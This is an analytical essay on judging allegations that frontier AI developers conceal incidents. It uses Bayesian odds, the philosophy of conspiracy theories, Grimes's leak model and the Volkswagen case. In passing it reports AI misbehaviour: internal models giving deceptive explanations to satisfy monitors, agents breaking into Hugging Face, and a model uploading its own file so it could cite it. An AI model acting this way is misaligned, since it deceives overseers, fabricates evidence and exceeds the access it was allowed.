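# Judging claims about AI developers' concealed conduct

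## What developers can hide and what a claim of concealment asserts

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of what the public knows about safety inside these companies comes from the companies themselves. Sometimes a journalist, a former employee or an injured third party alleges that one of them has hidden an incident in which a model did damage, a safety test that a model failed, or a decision that managers made against their staff's advice. Such allegations are hard to judge because the accused company usually holds the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry and listed safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the subjects on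 which outsiders lack information.

### What only the developer sees

A company trains a model in a run that can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months, and tests it during the run and afterwards. Many current models work as agents, browsing the web, running code and carrying out tasks over many steps, which the company's machines log. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and staff or monitoring software can read this text for signs that a model is cheating or covering up a mistake. Like any company, the developer also has internal records, such as messages, incident tickets and minutes of the meetings at which managers decided to release a model or hold it back. An outsider sees this material only if the company hands it over, an employee talks, or a court or regulator demands it. The exception is conduct that reaches beyond the company's own machines and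 leaves traces on somebody else's.

Outsiders know least about the models a company uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work within the lab: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the infrastructure. Outside evaluators can test a public model and users can complain about it, but a model that is never released gets neither kind of scrutiny.

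In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI systems and human control of them. Some internal systems reportedly gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors, according to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. In Daily Sabah's account, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied the deceptive explanations. The two companies hold the transcripts that would settle whether the systems gave them.

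### System cards and incident reports

A system card is a document, written by a developer's own staff and published alongside a new model, that describes the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards it put in place. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, drawn up to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI promises details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches". The framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. When something goes wrong, the company's response teams investigate, and the company then assesses whether the law requires it to report the incident or whether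 it should tell outsiders for other reasons.

Many episodes do not trigger any legal duty to report. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme for these in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It covers misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. Cases that are ready for disclosure go public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation go public within twelve. Complex cases, which typically involve third parties, have no fixed deadline. Employees whom the reviewers overrule can appeal to senior leadership.

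The stated threshold is low because, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes, an incident need not have caused harm or belong to a wider pattern. But people inside OpenAI make every decision in the process, including the one on appeal.

Published reports also vary in what they contain. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 incidents at the end of October 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Reports included a full account of the root cause for 24 per cent of the incidents and the exact model and version for 12 per cent. The ledger cannot include incidents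 that nobody reported, so the 70-day median may make the industry look quicker to disclose than it is.

The public record on internal models consists of scattered facts that companies chose to mention, several of which Charnock and colleagues collect. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has said that it tested its Mythos Preview model for alignment problems for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice both touch on internal use, but neither specifies which facts about it a developer must make public. Developers can therefore choose whether to publish what share of the changes to their training pipeline a human expert reviews, how long their agents run without a person steering them, or how much of their computing power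 goes to internal models.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports even if developers published them, and that a developer could understate its risks. They still think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written statement can later embarrass the company, but this holds only if someone eventually obtains evidence to check the statement against.

### Reasons for secrecy

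In this report, withholding means leaving something one knows unpublished, for any reason. Concealment is withholding something so that others won't find out, and a great deal of withholding has no such purpose. Concealment is coordinated when several people in an organisation agree to it or are told to keep it up.

Developers can defend secrecy most easily on security grounds. A detailed description of the software that monitors a company's agents would help an attacker evade it, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use the description too. Developers can also cite trade secrets, since the share of computing power that goes to internal work could reveal a new training run to a competitor well before release. Logs may contain the private data of users or of people whose systems an agent accessed. Lawyers advise clients to say little while liability is unresolved,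 and that advice is itself confidential. Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, which is a reason to wait until an inquiry is finished, and the owner of a vulnerable system should learn of the flaw before the public does.

Other reasons mainly serve the company. Weak test results damage its reputation, and news that its agents work with little human oversight may attract regulators. A company about to sell shares has a further motive, which was relevant in autumn 2026. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* discussed OpenAI's September disclosures alongside its delayed stock market listing, and Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by late November. A share sale can also encourage disclosure, since leaving a known risk out of the prospectus invites lawsuits. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reported that Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential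 risks to humanity" among its risk factors.

Motives of this kind prove little on their own, because every developer always has them, even one with nothing to hide. A company can also have several at once, as when it sincerely refuses to discuss an incident for security reasons but is also glad of the excuse. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed its agents' activity on a German wiki because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI thereby admitted that it withheld the information, but this does not settle whether it was concealing it.

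Sometimes a company is silent about what its systems did because it does not know, rather than because it is hiding something. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Martin (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI was unaware of this until Hugging Face told it "weeks later", but OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and its discovery to 20 July, only about a week later.

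A smaller case shows how a developer can first be unaware of an incident and then withhold it. An unreleased OpenAI model had correctly answered a question about large lakes, and when the task called for a web source, it uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* appears to date this upload to October 2025. OpenAI says it discovered the upload on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express, and it published the case on 16 September. If those dates are right, the company was unaware of the upload for about seven months and then withheld it for nearly four. The length of each period depends on the discovery date, which is an attestation, a developer's statement that no outside investigator has checked.

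### Five levels of claim

The claim "they covered it up" contains several assertions, and each needs its own proof. In an invented example, a university says that an agent belonging to Larkspur, an AI developer, destroyed the university's archive of river levels and that the company hid the destruction.

1. The event happened. The university's backups show that someone overwrote the archive on the night of 3 March. They do not show who.
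2. This developer's system or staff caused it. The server recorded an address at a cloud provider where Larkspur rents machines. Thousands of other customers rent machines there too. A stranger may also have been running Larkspur's public model, in which case the system was Larkspur's but the instructions were not.
3. The developer knew. Larkspur's logs contain the command that overwrote the files. A line in a log that nobody has read is not knowledge, however, so the claim needs a person who saw it and a date.
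4. The developer chose not to tell. An engineer read an alert about the archive on 10 March, and by June the university had heard nothing. Perhaps managers discussed the matter and decided to keep quiet. Perhaps the ticket was lying in a queue with four thousand others. A message in which someone weighs telling the university and decides against it would prove the choice, and so prove withholding. Concealment needs evidence of the purpose as well.
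5. The developer suppressed inquiry or speech. A manager forbade staff to mention the archive, or deleted the logs, or threatened the university's administrator with a lawsuit.

Proving one claim on this list does not prove the claims above it, and does not reliably prove those below it. For example, Larkspur's lawyers might forbid all talk of the archive before anyone has established whether Larkspur's agent was involved, and the agent might turn out to have had no part in it. Larkspur would then have suppressed discussion of an event it did not cause.

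Doubts about the separate levels also add up. Someone who gives each of the five levels an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier levels hold, should give the complete accusation about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power), so it is more likely to be false than true.

The same list also applies to denials. In September 2026, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unanticipated ways, but that it considered none of these actions breaches. OpenAI thus acknowledged the event and its own part in it, and disputed only how serious it was.

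### Weighing evidence in odds

How far a piece of evidence should move an outsider depends on two quantities. The base rate is how often something of this kind happens, before one considers the evidence of the case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

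Suppose Larkspur's agents carry out 10 of every 100 intrusions like the one at the university. The odds that they were responsible for this one are then 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The university then finds that the intruder left a notes file in an unusual format. Larkspur's agents leave such a file in 60 per cent of their intrusions, and other intruders do so in 5 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 60 / 5 = 12. The new odds are 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 per cent. If the base rate had been 1 in 100, the same file would have raised the probability to only about 11 per cent.

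The file is evidence about level two. If Larkspur's agent did it, the file is about as likely to turn up whether or not anyone at Larkspur read the logs, so the likelihood ratio for level three is close to 1 and the file barely changes the odds at that level.

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again only if it adds something to the first. Daily Sabah, Tom's Hardware and IBTimes UK (in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*) all retold what Mills had reported. Reading all four articles gives more detail than reading one, but the evidence that the claims are true still comes from a single investigation.

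Base rates are hard to find. OpenAI warned that its six reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. According to Mother Jones, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, that most of the results were not public, and that no tangible harm was known to have resulted. If that is right, incidents normally go unpublished, and a company's not publishing a particular one is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

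An outsider can err by believing a false accusation or by missing a true one. Believing a false accusation harms people who did nothing wrong and may discourage developers from volunteering information. Missing a true one leaves the university without an explanation, other operators exposed to the same agent, and officials writing rules based on a mistaken account of what happened. Demanding more proof makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, so how much to demand depends on what the outsider plans to do with the claim. At 57 per cent, the university has ample reason to ask Larkspur for its logs, but not enough to announce that Larkspur's agent destroyed the archive.

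## Whether claims of coordinated secrecy can be dismissed in advance

In the invented Larkspur case, the university estimates a 57 per cent probability that the company's agent overwrote the university's archive of river levels. Suppose the university now adds that four people at Larkspur found out and agreed to tell nobody. Some readers will stop considering the university's case at that point because they distrust any allegation of conspiracy.

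In philosophy, generalism is the view that one may distrust claims of conspiracy as a class, before examining their evidence. Particularism is the view that one must judge each claim on its own evidence. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, describes particularism as the dominant view among philosophers but argues against it. If the strongest form of generalism were right, a developer accused of concealment would hardly need to answer the accusation.

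### Arguments for distrusting them as a class

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, attacked what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that events in society are "the results of direct design by some powerful individuals or groups" (quoted in Dentith and Keeley, *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*). He objected that plans rarely work out as intended, because other people's actions interfere and every action has side effects. For example, someone who sets out to buy a house does not want to raise house prices, but an extra buyer on the market tends to raise them.

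This argument works against people who see deliberate planning everywhere, but it is weak against the university, which alleges only that four people kept quiet about one ticket. The philosopher Charles Pigden raised a similar objection in *Popper Revisited* (1995). He argued that most conspiracy theories do not claim that anyone had complete control, and that a plot that goes wrong can still explain what happened.

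Brian Keeley (1999) makes an argument that is harder to answer, about how such theories change over time. *Of Conspiracy Theories* takes as its example the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. On one theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had been watching the bombers, lost track of them, and afterwards hid their blunder. At first only those agents and their immediate superiors need to be lying. But the FBI then investigated and reported no cover-up, and reporters did not expose one either, so a believer has to add the FBI and then the reporters to the plot. Eventually he distrusts so many people and institutions that he has little reason left to believe anything he has not seen for himself. Keeley points out that almost everyone relies on other people's word even to know that a platypus is a mammal.

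People with a secret, unlike the neutrinos a physicist studies, may obstruct an inquiry, and an investigator should then expect missing and misleading evidence. So Keeley does not make the more familiar complaint that conspiracy theories are unfalsifiable. Richard Nixon diverted the early Watergate investigations, and anyone who gave up at the first contrary finding would have abandoned a true theory. Keeley had hoped to show that nobody should ever believe a conspiracy theory, as David Hume did for miracles. As Hagen (2022) recounts in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley found that this would not work, because some conspiracy theories, unlike miracles, have turned out to be true. He could find no test that separates the good ones from the bad in advance.

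Other generalists appeal to expertise. Neil Levy argued in *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories* (2007) that people should start out sceptical of any theory that contradicts the relevant epistemic authorities, meaning the people and institutions whose work is to establish such facts. Nobody can check more than a small fraction of what they believe, and a network of engineers, academics and journalists who test one another's claims is more reliable than someone working alone.

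In *Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures* (2009), the American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that believers in conspiracy theories overrate officials' ability to keep secrets in an open society. They also thought that many believers reason sensibly from the little they hear, which all points the same way. They proposed, among other cures, that government agents join online groups and argue with the members, in one version under false identities. That version would require officials to keep a secret, which fits poorly with the pair's doubts that officials can do so.

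In *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), Quassim Cassam distinguishes ordinary accounts of conspiracies, such as a historian's account of a coup, from Conspiracy Theories with capital letters. He describes the latter as speculative, contrarian and amateurish, and thinks they serve mainly as political propaganda. This lets him distrust them without distrusting historians. But deciding which group a new accusation belongs to usually takes evidence. The university's complaint is contrarian because it contradicts Larkspur, and it will be amateurish if the university has no forensic staff, but neither trait is much help in judging whether four people at Larkspur agreed to keep quiet.

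Research on people who believe conspiracy theories has the same limit. Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, reanalysed eight studies with 8,590 participants to examine how conspiracism relates to belief in theories that contradict each other. Such research may help in judging a witness who believes every conspiracy theory he hears, but it cannot establish whether a particular company deleted a particular log.

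Boudry's own suspicion of these theories rests on how easily people can make them up. For almost any event, one can name somebody who benefited, suppose that they arranged it in secret, and attribute the lack of evidence to their skill. Such a theory fits missing evidence as well as it would fit a confession. In the terms of the previous section, its supporters treat every finding as having a likelihood ratio of at least 1, which is impossible for any real hypothesis. If finding the command in Larkspur's logs would raise the probability that its agent was responsible, then a thorough search that fails to find it must lower that probability.

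### The reply from history

In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom* (2007), Pigden replied that a rule against believing or investigating conspiracy theories would rule out much of what people know. If a conspiracy theory is any theory that posits a conspiracy, the rule would let people believe that searchers discovered gunpowder beneath Parliament in 1605, but not that Guy Fawkes and his confederates had put it there. The Moscow show trial of 1938 would have no permissible explanation. Either the defendants had plotted against the Soviet state or Stalin and others had plotted to frame them, and the rule forbids believing either. The rule would also have barred the reporters Woodward and Bernstein from investigating Watergate.

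Some steps of this reply are stronger than others, but Pigden is plainly right that people often conspire, and not only in politics. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public or a scheme to raise prices. Bribery and fraud also need secrecy to work. So a claim that several employees hid something from the public describes a familiar kind of event.

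Generalists can reply that they never meant to dismiss every theory about a plot, and Pigden tests some narrower definitions. Under one, a conspiracy theory must also contradict the official account and accuse officials of wrongdoing. Before the Iraq war, a person in London could then properly believe that Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda, but a person in Baghdad could not, because their governments gave different official accounts. Nor could anyone properly have believed that Nixon had covered up the Watergate burglary until that became the official view. If the same rule applied to companies, no one could properly believe in a cover-up until the company admitted it.

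Somebody must take a claim of conspiracy seriously enough to investigate it before anyone can prove it. This is a problem even for a more cautious generalist, who might promise to believe in a conspiracy once somebody proves it. Pigden's reply thus defeats both a ban on believing such claims and a ban on investigating them.

But he goes further and concludes that theories that posit conspiracies are not much more likely to be false than theories that explain the same events without a conspiracy. This does not follow from the frequency of conspiracies. Suppose that historians have confirmed 50 conspiracies of some kind. If people made 100 such accusations, half of them were true, but if people made 5,000, only 1 per cent were. The history books would contain the same 50 cases either way, because historians seldom record accusations that were never confirmed.

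Ruling out claims of coordinated secrecy in advance amounts to setting their prior odds at zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. With a low base rate, strong evidence can still make a claim probable. If one accusation of coordinated concealment in 50 is true, the odds start at 1 to 49, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the probability to about 67 per cent. From a base rate of 1 in 500, the same evidence raises it only to about 17 per cent.

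A particularist can accept all of this. M R. X. Dentith defends particularism in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* (2019), arguing that people should judge a claim of conspiracy on the evidence. How often such conspiracies happen is part of that evidence. It makes sense to compare the claim with rival explanations of the same facts. At Larkspur, the main rival explanation is that nobody got round to the ticket about the archive, and such neglect is common in large organisations.

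The base rate should also come from similar cases. A rate that combined price-fixing cartels with claims of faked moon landings would be useless for judging either. Nobody has published a rate for concealment by AI developers, so outsiders who estimate the probability of coordinated concealment are choosing their own base rate and should state it.

### When the accused company keeps the evidence

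Keeley's argument depends on independent bodies having investigated. The FBI could examine the wreckage in Oklahoma City and question witnesses, so its failure to report a cover-up was some evidence against one. When a developer uses a model only internally, often nobody outside has seen the logs. The university can accuse four people at Larkspur without accusing regulators or the press of lying, since neither has had anything to examine. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) draws the same distinction, arguing that only theories about conspiracies with a pervasive influence on public institutions require widespread distrust of those institutions.

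This changes once somebody independent gains access. Suppose an auditor searches Larkspur's logs for the command that overwrote the archive and reports finding nothing. Suppose also that an honest auditor would miss such a command 10 per cent of the time, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that Larkspur has corrupted the auditor. The chance of this report is about 12 per cent if Larkspur's agent overwrote the archive, and close to 100 per cent if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.12, and the university's probability that the agent did it falls from 57 per cent to about 14 per cent. If the cloud provider then searches its own separate records just as reliably and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

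The calculation already includes the possibility that Larkspur had corrupted both of them, and gives it very little weight, though the university could still insist on it. So it matters a great deal who would have to be lying for an accusation to be true, and whether those people have seen the evidence.

Deference is more complicated when the best-informed authority is the accused. Larkspur's engineers know more about its agents than anyone else does, but Levy's reason for deferring is that the members of a network check one another. Outsiders cannot check Larkspur's engineers, whose employer has an interest in the answer. An outsider should still defer to AI specialists on general questions, such as whether an agent could overwrite an archive without being told to, because researchers at universities and rival companies would correct a wrong answer. But to defer on whether anyone at Larkspur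 read the alert on 10 March, an outsider needs a source who has seen the records, does not answer to Larkspur, and publishes enough for others to catch mistakes.

If no such person exists, there is nobody to defer to. Larkspur's answer is then testimony, and its weight depends on how likely the company would be to give the same answer if the accusation were true. A denial it would issue either way barely changes the probability that the accusation is true. The same test applies to the university's word, since the university has lost an archive and may be looking for somebody to pay for it.

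Calling an accusation a conspiracy theory adds no evidence against it. Pigden gives the example of Tony Blair, who used the phrase when he was British prime minister to dismiss a report that President Bush had considered bombing the broadcaster al-Jazeera. Pigden notes that Britain's attorney general was at the time prosecuting the people who had leaked the memo behind the report.

### Would somebody have talked?

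People often dismiss a claim of coordinated secrecy because they think one of the participants would have talked by now. Keeley finds it implausible that not one employee of the bureau in Oklahoma would have told the press, a lover or a relative. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that Keeley is expressing personal incredulity. He adds that outsiders have no idea how many such secrets people tell their friends and families, because most of those conversations stay private.

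Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on the argument. His formula, for a secret that a constant number of people share, is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance that the secret has come out within t years. N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep the secret for a year, so φ is the chance that at least one does not. Grimes uses φ as a constant yearly rate of leaks. He assumes that a single leak is enough to expose the secret, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders.

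To estimate p he used three secrets that had come out, and assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it did. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale under a programme called PRISM. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials observed Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld penicillin after it had become an effective treatment. Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist at the FBI's laboratory, exposed the use of unsound forensic methods there. Putting Grimes's inputs back into his formula reproduces his results:

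| Secret | People counted | Years hidden | Yearly leak chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes took the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to be generous to conspirators. He applied it to some popular theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known that the moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have passed 95 per cent in under four years.

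His summary states that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but the formula does not support this in the ordinary sense of those words. With 1,000 people and a leak chance of 4.09 in a million, the chance of exposure takes about 170 years to reach 50 per cent. The paper's limit of roughly 1,000 people comes from a much stricter threshold, a 5 per cent chance of exposure within about ten years.

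Accusations against AI developers usually involve smaller and more recent secrets. Suppose 200 staff have shared a secret for three months. At Grimes's preferred figure of 4.09 in a million, the yearly rate φ is about 0.0008, and the chance of a leak in those three months is about 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. The FBI figure, which is sixty times higher, gives about 1.2 per cent. Even if all 5,000 employees of a company knew a secret for a whole year, the chance of a leak at Grimes's figure would be only 2 per cent. The model is therefore no reason to reject a claim about a small, recent secret. It doesn't support the claim either, since three months without a leak would also be expected if there were no secret.

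Employees of AI companies may talk more readily than intelligence officers, and some have already spoken to reporters. So suppose instead that each of the 200 has a 1 per cent chance per year of giving the secret away. Together they should produce about two leaks a year, or half a leak in three months. The chance of at least one leak in three months is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. The formula gives about 20 per cent, which is too low.

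The discrepancy arises because Grimes uses φ, a probability that cannot exceed 1, where the formula needs a rate, which can. With φ capped at 1, the chance of exposure in three months can never rise above 22 per cent, however many people know and however careless they are. Even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would take about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Without the cap, the moon-landing secret would reach 95 per cent in about 1.8 years instead of 3.7. The cap therefore lowers the estimated chance of exposure, but the difference is negligible when few people know and p is tiny.

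Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a different error about five weeks after the paper appeared. Multiplying φ by t is right only if the number of people who know stays constant. The original paper had also used this shortcut for secrets whose keepers gradually die. For 5,000 such people, with a leak chance of 5 in a million, it showed the chance of exposure peaking at 38 per cent after 29 years and then falling. But the chance that a secret has come out by a certain date cannot fall as the date moves later. The corrected formula adds up the changing rate over time:

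L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

The correction also changed a result for one-off events. The original paper had the risk of exposure passing 5 per cent at around 650 participants, but the correction says it takes about 1,328 for the risk to pass that level within ten years. Grimes maintained that his conclusions stood because he had worked them out for a constant number of people, and he was right about that. However, both the correction and his later restatement of the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* kept the cap.

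In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the values Grimes used in the model "completely unsupportable". Their main weakness is the count of people. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM were the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing of the program, and the figure of 6,700 was the modern officer corps of the whole US Public Health Service. Grimes chose high counts deliberately, because they lower p, the estimated chance that any one person leaks. But anyone who applies that p to 200 people who know a secret combines a leak rate based on whole agencies with a count of insiders. If only 1,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, the same method gives a leak chance about thirty times higher.

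### Learning only from secrets that came out

Grimes could study only secrets that had been exposed, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. For example, out of 100 secrets with the same number of keepers, ten might come out after five years while the other ninety are still hidden after twenty. A researcher who knows only about the ten sees ten exposures in 50 years of secrecy, a rate of 20 per cent a year. The rate for all 100 is ten exposures in 1,850 years of secrecy, or about 0.5 per cent a year, so the researcher's estimate is 37 times too high.

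Grimes concedes that using exposed cases may bias his leak rate upwards, but he thinks his generous estimates of how many people were involved more than offset this. He may be right, but nobody can check, because that would require counting the conspiracies that remain secret. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen cites, makes this objection to the general claim that conspiracies tend to fail, because people who make it know how many were exposed but cannot know how many were not. The figure of 4 in a million is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum.

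Dentith objects that none of the three whistleblowers belonged to the conspiracies they exposed. Hagen accepts part of this, but points out that all three worked in or for the institutions concerned, so Grimes can still count them as insiders. However, Grimes's model does not estimate how many colleagues were in a position to notice the conspiracy, which depends on how the organisation divides up its work and may have little to do with its size.

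A leak may also fail to expose anything. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who worked at the agency, also tried to raise the alarm. Hagen notes that their disclosures changed little, and that Snowden succeeded seven years after Klein because he brought documents. Buxtun made several attempts before the Tuskegee story broke, and Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors. Anyone inclined to reject an accusation because nobody has talked should first check whether somebody did and was ignored.

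Hagen argues that the Tuskegee study was unethical from its start in 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years, not the 25 that Grimes counts. He is right about the ethics, but the correction only lowers that case's leak chance from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. Hagen also claims that, given this precedent, no valid analysis could justify dismissing a theory about several thousand conspirators and four decades of secrecy. That goes too far, because a single 40-year secret proves that such secrecy is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. Tuskegee is also a strange example of secrecy, since the researchers published their findings in medical journals while deceiving the men they studied.

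### Volkswagen's diesel software

Outsiders sometimes expose secrets. According to *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition*, a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI stole evidence of one real conspiracy from an FBI field office and gave it to the press. Outsiders also exposed Volkswagen, but by lawful means, and its case is closer to that of a developer that hides a failed safety test.

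From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the standard laboratory emissions test, ran the emissions controls fully during it, and cut them back on the road. In the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that supervisors had pursued this design from 2006, after realising that the engine could not otherwise meet American limits. The public learned of it in September 2015, about nine years after that work began.

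Researchers at West Virginia University found the first strong evidence. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, they fitted diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. After the results appeared in 2014, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems were to blame and recalled cars for a supposed repair. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars and found their emissions still too high. American regulators then withheld approval of the next year's diesel models. In August 2015, according to the statement of facts, an employee told California officials about the software against his supervisors' instructions, and the company formally admitted using it the following month.

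The road measurements showed that Volkswagen's cars broke the limit, but not that anybody at the company knew why. A faulty component remained a possible explanation for more than a year, until further tests and an employee's account ruled it out. Anyone who alleged deliberate cheating in 2014 was alleging a conspiracy at one of the world's largest companies and contradicting its engineers. But the allegation did not imply that the regulators were lying, because the cars had complied in their laboratory tests.

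Grimes's formula gives very different answers for Volkswagen depending on how many people are assumed to have known. If all of the company's roughly 600,000 employees had known, the chance of a leak within nine years would have been above 99.9 per cent, and a sceptic could have dismissed the accusation on that basis. Criminal investigators in Germany and the United States eventually named dozens of suspects. If 50 people knew, the chance was about 0.2 per cent. The first employee to tell the regulators did so more than a year after road tests had exposed the company.

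The researchers could make those measurements because anyone can hire a Volkswagen and drive it. Outside researchers don't have that kind of access to a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

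## What a developer's silence shows

When outsiders cannot test a model, often their only evidence is that its developer has announced nothing. The company's defenders may take this as a sign that nothing went wrong, and its critics as a sign that it is hiding something. How much either side can infer depends on how often the kind of incident in question becomes public.

### How far silence lowers the odds

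Let a be the probability that an incident happened, before one considers the silence, and let d be the probability that the public would know about it by now if it had happened. The public can hear nothing for two reasons. Either the incident happened and has not come out, which has probability a(1 − d), or it never happened, which has probability 1 − a. Together these come to 1 − ad, so:

probability of an incident, given silence = a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

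If the prior probability a is 0.5 and nine in ten such incidents become public, silence lowers the probability to 9 per cent. If only two in ten become public, silence lowers it only to 44 per cent. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 − d, where d is the share of incidents that become public, so silence is reassuring only where incidents usually become public.

A low d is not a reason for alarm either. Under this formula, silence can never make an incident more probable, because 1 − d cannot exceed 1. If the incident had a prior probability of 5 per cent and d is 0.2, silence lowers it to about 4 per cent.

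Silence can still make withholding more probable. Suppose that companies like Larkspur carry out 1,000 long test runs, and that in 500 of them an agent gets into a stranger's server. The companies notice 300 of these intrusions and publish 100, and nobody else discovers the other 400, so d is 0.2. The public hears nothing about 900 runs. Of these, 500 had no intrusion, 200 had one that the company missed, and 200 had one that the company knew about and did not disclose. An outsider who hears nothing about a particular run should put the chance of an intrusion at 44 per cent, and the chance that the company is withholding one at only 22 per cent. The chance of concealment is lower still, because companies will have kept quiet about some of those 200 runs for other reasons.

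The value of d also grows with time. Suppose that 40 per cent of incidents eventually become public, half of those within 70 days, which is the median delay in Manifold Security's ledger of agent incidents. Then d is 0.2 after 70 days and never rises above 0.4.

### How long incidents have taken to come out

The obvious way to estimate d is to look at when past incidents became public and who revealed them.

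Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where staff discussed it. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which relays an investigation by the New York Times, says that the company told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, reasoning that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without ties to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, thought this reasoning was inadequate because a state such as China could have got in just as easily. The newspaper published the story in July 2024.

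If that account is right, OpenAI knew about the breach and chose not to tell the public. Its reasons answer the question of whether customers needed a warning, but not Aschenbrenner's question of whether the company could protect its technology. Neither reason shows that OpenAI meant to hide how weak its security was, though its silence had that effect.

The breach also provides a rough check on Grimes's estimated leak rates. If 400 employees knew for 15 months before somebody told the newspaper, that is one leak in 500 person-years, or 0.2 per cent per person per year. Grimes's preferred figure is about 500 times lower. But this secret is on record only because it leaked, so 0.2 per cent is probably too high.

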